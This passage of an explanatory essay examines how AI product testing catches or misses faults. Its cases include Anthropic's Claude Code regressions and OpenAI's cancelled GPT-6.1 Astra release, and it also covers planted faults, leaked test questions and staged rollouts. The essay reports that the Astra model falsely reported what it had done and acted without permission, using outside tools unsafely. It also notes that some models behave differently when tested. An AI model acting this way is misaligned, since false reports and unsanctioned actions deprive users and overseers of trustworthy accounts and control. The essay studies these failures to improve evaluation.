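Half a year later, people again complained that Claude had got worse. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints on 14 April, nine days before the company reset subscribers' usage limits to make up for the problems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes to the software around the model. The servers running the model were fine this time, so continuous tests of the model alone would have found nothing wrong.

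One of these changes was a misjudged trade-off. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort because people sometimes had to wait a long time for answers. Its tests had shown slightly worse results, which it considered acceptable in exchange for speed. Customers disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. An accuracy test can measure how much accuracy is lost, but it can't show whether customers would accept that loss for faster answers.

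On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug that was much harder to find. The software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working with little record of why it had made its earlier choices. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff used the software without catching the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the sessions where engineers looked for it.

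Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests newer models could catch some faults that people miss, if they don't raise too many false alarms.

The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep most final answers under 100 words and the text between actions under 25. Weeks of internal testing had shown no drop in any score. When Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. A small drop on one test out of many could be chance, but that is less likely when two models show the same drop.

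Anthropic plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions. It also plans to have more of its staff use the same version as the public, and to gradually roll out any change that might lower quality. These measures match the causes well, but outsiders can judge whether they work only if the company publishes how many faults still get through.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

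OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a *Wall Street Journal* report, Zeff (2026) says the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

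Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the shelved model had improved in areas such as "laziness" but did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authority or reporting its work, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. An overall score could have hidden these failures, because finishing more tasks might have outweighed the false reports. Users would also have struggled to spot the problem, since a false report of finished work looks like a true one.

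The tests could catch this fault because they measured the right property and OpenAI was willing to act on the results. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment test that could block even internal use. In 2025, it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress. The company's policy had become stricter, although the GPT-4o episode may not have been the reason.

### What do these cases prove about testing?

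These cases show that careful companies can miss serious faults and that a test can stop a bad release, but not how often either happens. The public hears about faults that testing misses but rarely about those a company quietly fixes, which makes testing look less effective than it is. The cases also leave out faults nobody has noticed, which has the opposite effect.

The model in the Astra case never reached the public, so nobody knows how much harm withholding it prevented. The case also does not show that the same tests would have caught a routing fault or a bug in idle sessions.

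Pan and colleagues suggest public registries that record failures alongside the number of systems in use, hours of work or tool calls. Researchers could use these to compare failure rates, but not to learn what share of faults testing catches.

A company can estimate the share of faults its tests catch by planting some. If it adds 20 faults to copies of a product and its tests find 16, the tests catch an estimated 80% of faults of that kind, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%. The estimate is of little use for faults that nobody thought to plant.

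### Test requests that differ from real ones

Test cases tend to be tidier than real work. A typical automated test sends its messages one right after another, so it would never trigger a bug that appears only after an hour's pause. In a medical example from the CSET project on image recognition, a model is trained on images from one type of scanner and then receives images from a hospital that uses another.

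The best remedy is to draw test cases from real use, as the refund shop did. Jones and colleagues also recommend using past requests or a small trial with real users. But the test has to reproduce the conditions of use as well as the messages. If 2% of sessions include a long pause, a random sample of 300 sessions will contain about six of them, but replaying the messages without the pauses will still miss the bug.

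Past requests are also a poor guide to uses that are still growing. OpenAI admitted after the GPT-4o episode that it had not focused on how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Privacy protections can also slow the search for faults, as Anthropic's did in 2025 by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, which is another reason to make test cases look like real work.

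### Leaked questions and tuning to the test

A model may answer a leaked question from memory, which can make it look more reliable than it is. If a model has memorised the answers to half the questions and fails 4% of the time on the rest, its measured failure rate is 2%. This is a real concern for public tests because, as described earlier, models from three companies could reproduce details of SWE-bench Verified problems from memory.

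A private test set prevents most leaks if its owner also keeps the questions out of later training data. But outsiders cannot check its answer key for errors, and they have to trust whoever reports the score. A team can look for leaks by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model does much worse on the new questions, it was probably trained on the old ones.

Developers can also make a private test misleading by using it too often. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of an agent on the same 300 questions, and every version has a true accuracy of 90%. If their scores vary independently, the best will score about 93% by luck. The team will choose that version, but it will still be only 90% accurate with customers. Scores on the same questions usually rise and fall together to some extent, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

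A locked set like the refund shop's avoids this problem, but it does not help if the team is measuring the wrong thing. Most changes to training in the image-recognition study improved only one measure, so CSET warns that unmeasured properties, including real-world performance, may not improve. A team should therefore keep some measures out of its targets and check whether they improve too.

### When the measurement itself breaks

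*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a fault in TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models. A coding error made the software use one average for a whole passage instead of a separate value for each token. The loss, an error score that normally falls as training progresses, looked normal throughout. A contributor discovered the error only by comparing the code with a published specification.

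Bajaj separates cases where a suitable check exists but nobody has installed it from cases where no available signal could reveal the fault. The missing sycophancy test seems to belong to the first group. Bajaj puts the TRL error in the second, but someone found it by reading a specification, so the line between the groups depends on what counts as an available signal.

Of 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent, meaning they gave no signal that the operators' existing checks could detect. The share among all AI failures could differ, because the incidents came from sources such as court documents and companies' own accounts, which exclude failures that nobody discovered. Bajaj also counts failures of the evaluation system as silent by definition, so the percentage depends partly on how many of those are in the collection.

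A team can check whether a measurement works by trying it on a deliberately damaged copy of the system, like the agent with a missing tool described earlier. Anthropic's new tests follow the same principle, since they aim to distinguish working versions from broken ones. Comparing results with an independent source, such as a specification or a person's own calculation, helps catch faults that affect the system and its test in the same way.

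### Do staged releases and outside testers catch the rest?

A staged release can miss small faults if too few people take part in its early stages. Suppose customers normally complain about one request in 500. A new fault spoils 0.8% of requests, and one in ten of the people affected complains. In a trial of 10,000 requests, the company should expect 28 complaints instead of 20. Chance alone would produce at least 28 about one time in 20, so the company might reasonably ignore the increase. With 100,000 requests, it should expect 280 complaints instead of 200, an increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

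How long a test runs matters as well as how many people it includes. Anthropic plans to use "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it reaches more users. Such a period could have revealed the bug in idle sessions, because some people would have left their work and come back. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update to everyone within two days and recognised the problem two days later. Pausing at a tenth of its users might have shown the same signs while affecting far fewer people. But the A/B test had already involved a small group without alerting OpenAI to the problem, so a pause would have helped only if OpenAI had looked at more than approval ratings.

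Outside testers may think of things the company's own staff have not. The best evidence in the cases above comes from ordinary customers, whose reports led Anthropic to find its faults both times. A hired team of ten cannot match the variety of millions of users, but it can work before release and see private details under a signed agreement.

Comparing two teams' findings can also help estimate how many faults remain. Suppose the company's testers find 20 faults and an outside team finds 15, ten of which are the same. The company's testers found two thirds of the faults the outside team found, so they have probably found about two thirds of all the faults, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25, leaving about five. This works only if the teams search independently. If both look in the same obvious places, or rely on AI judges that miss the same faults, their findings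 will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.
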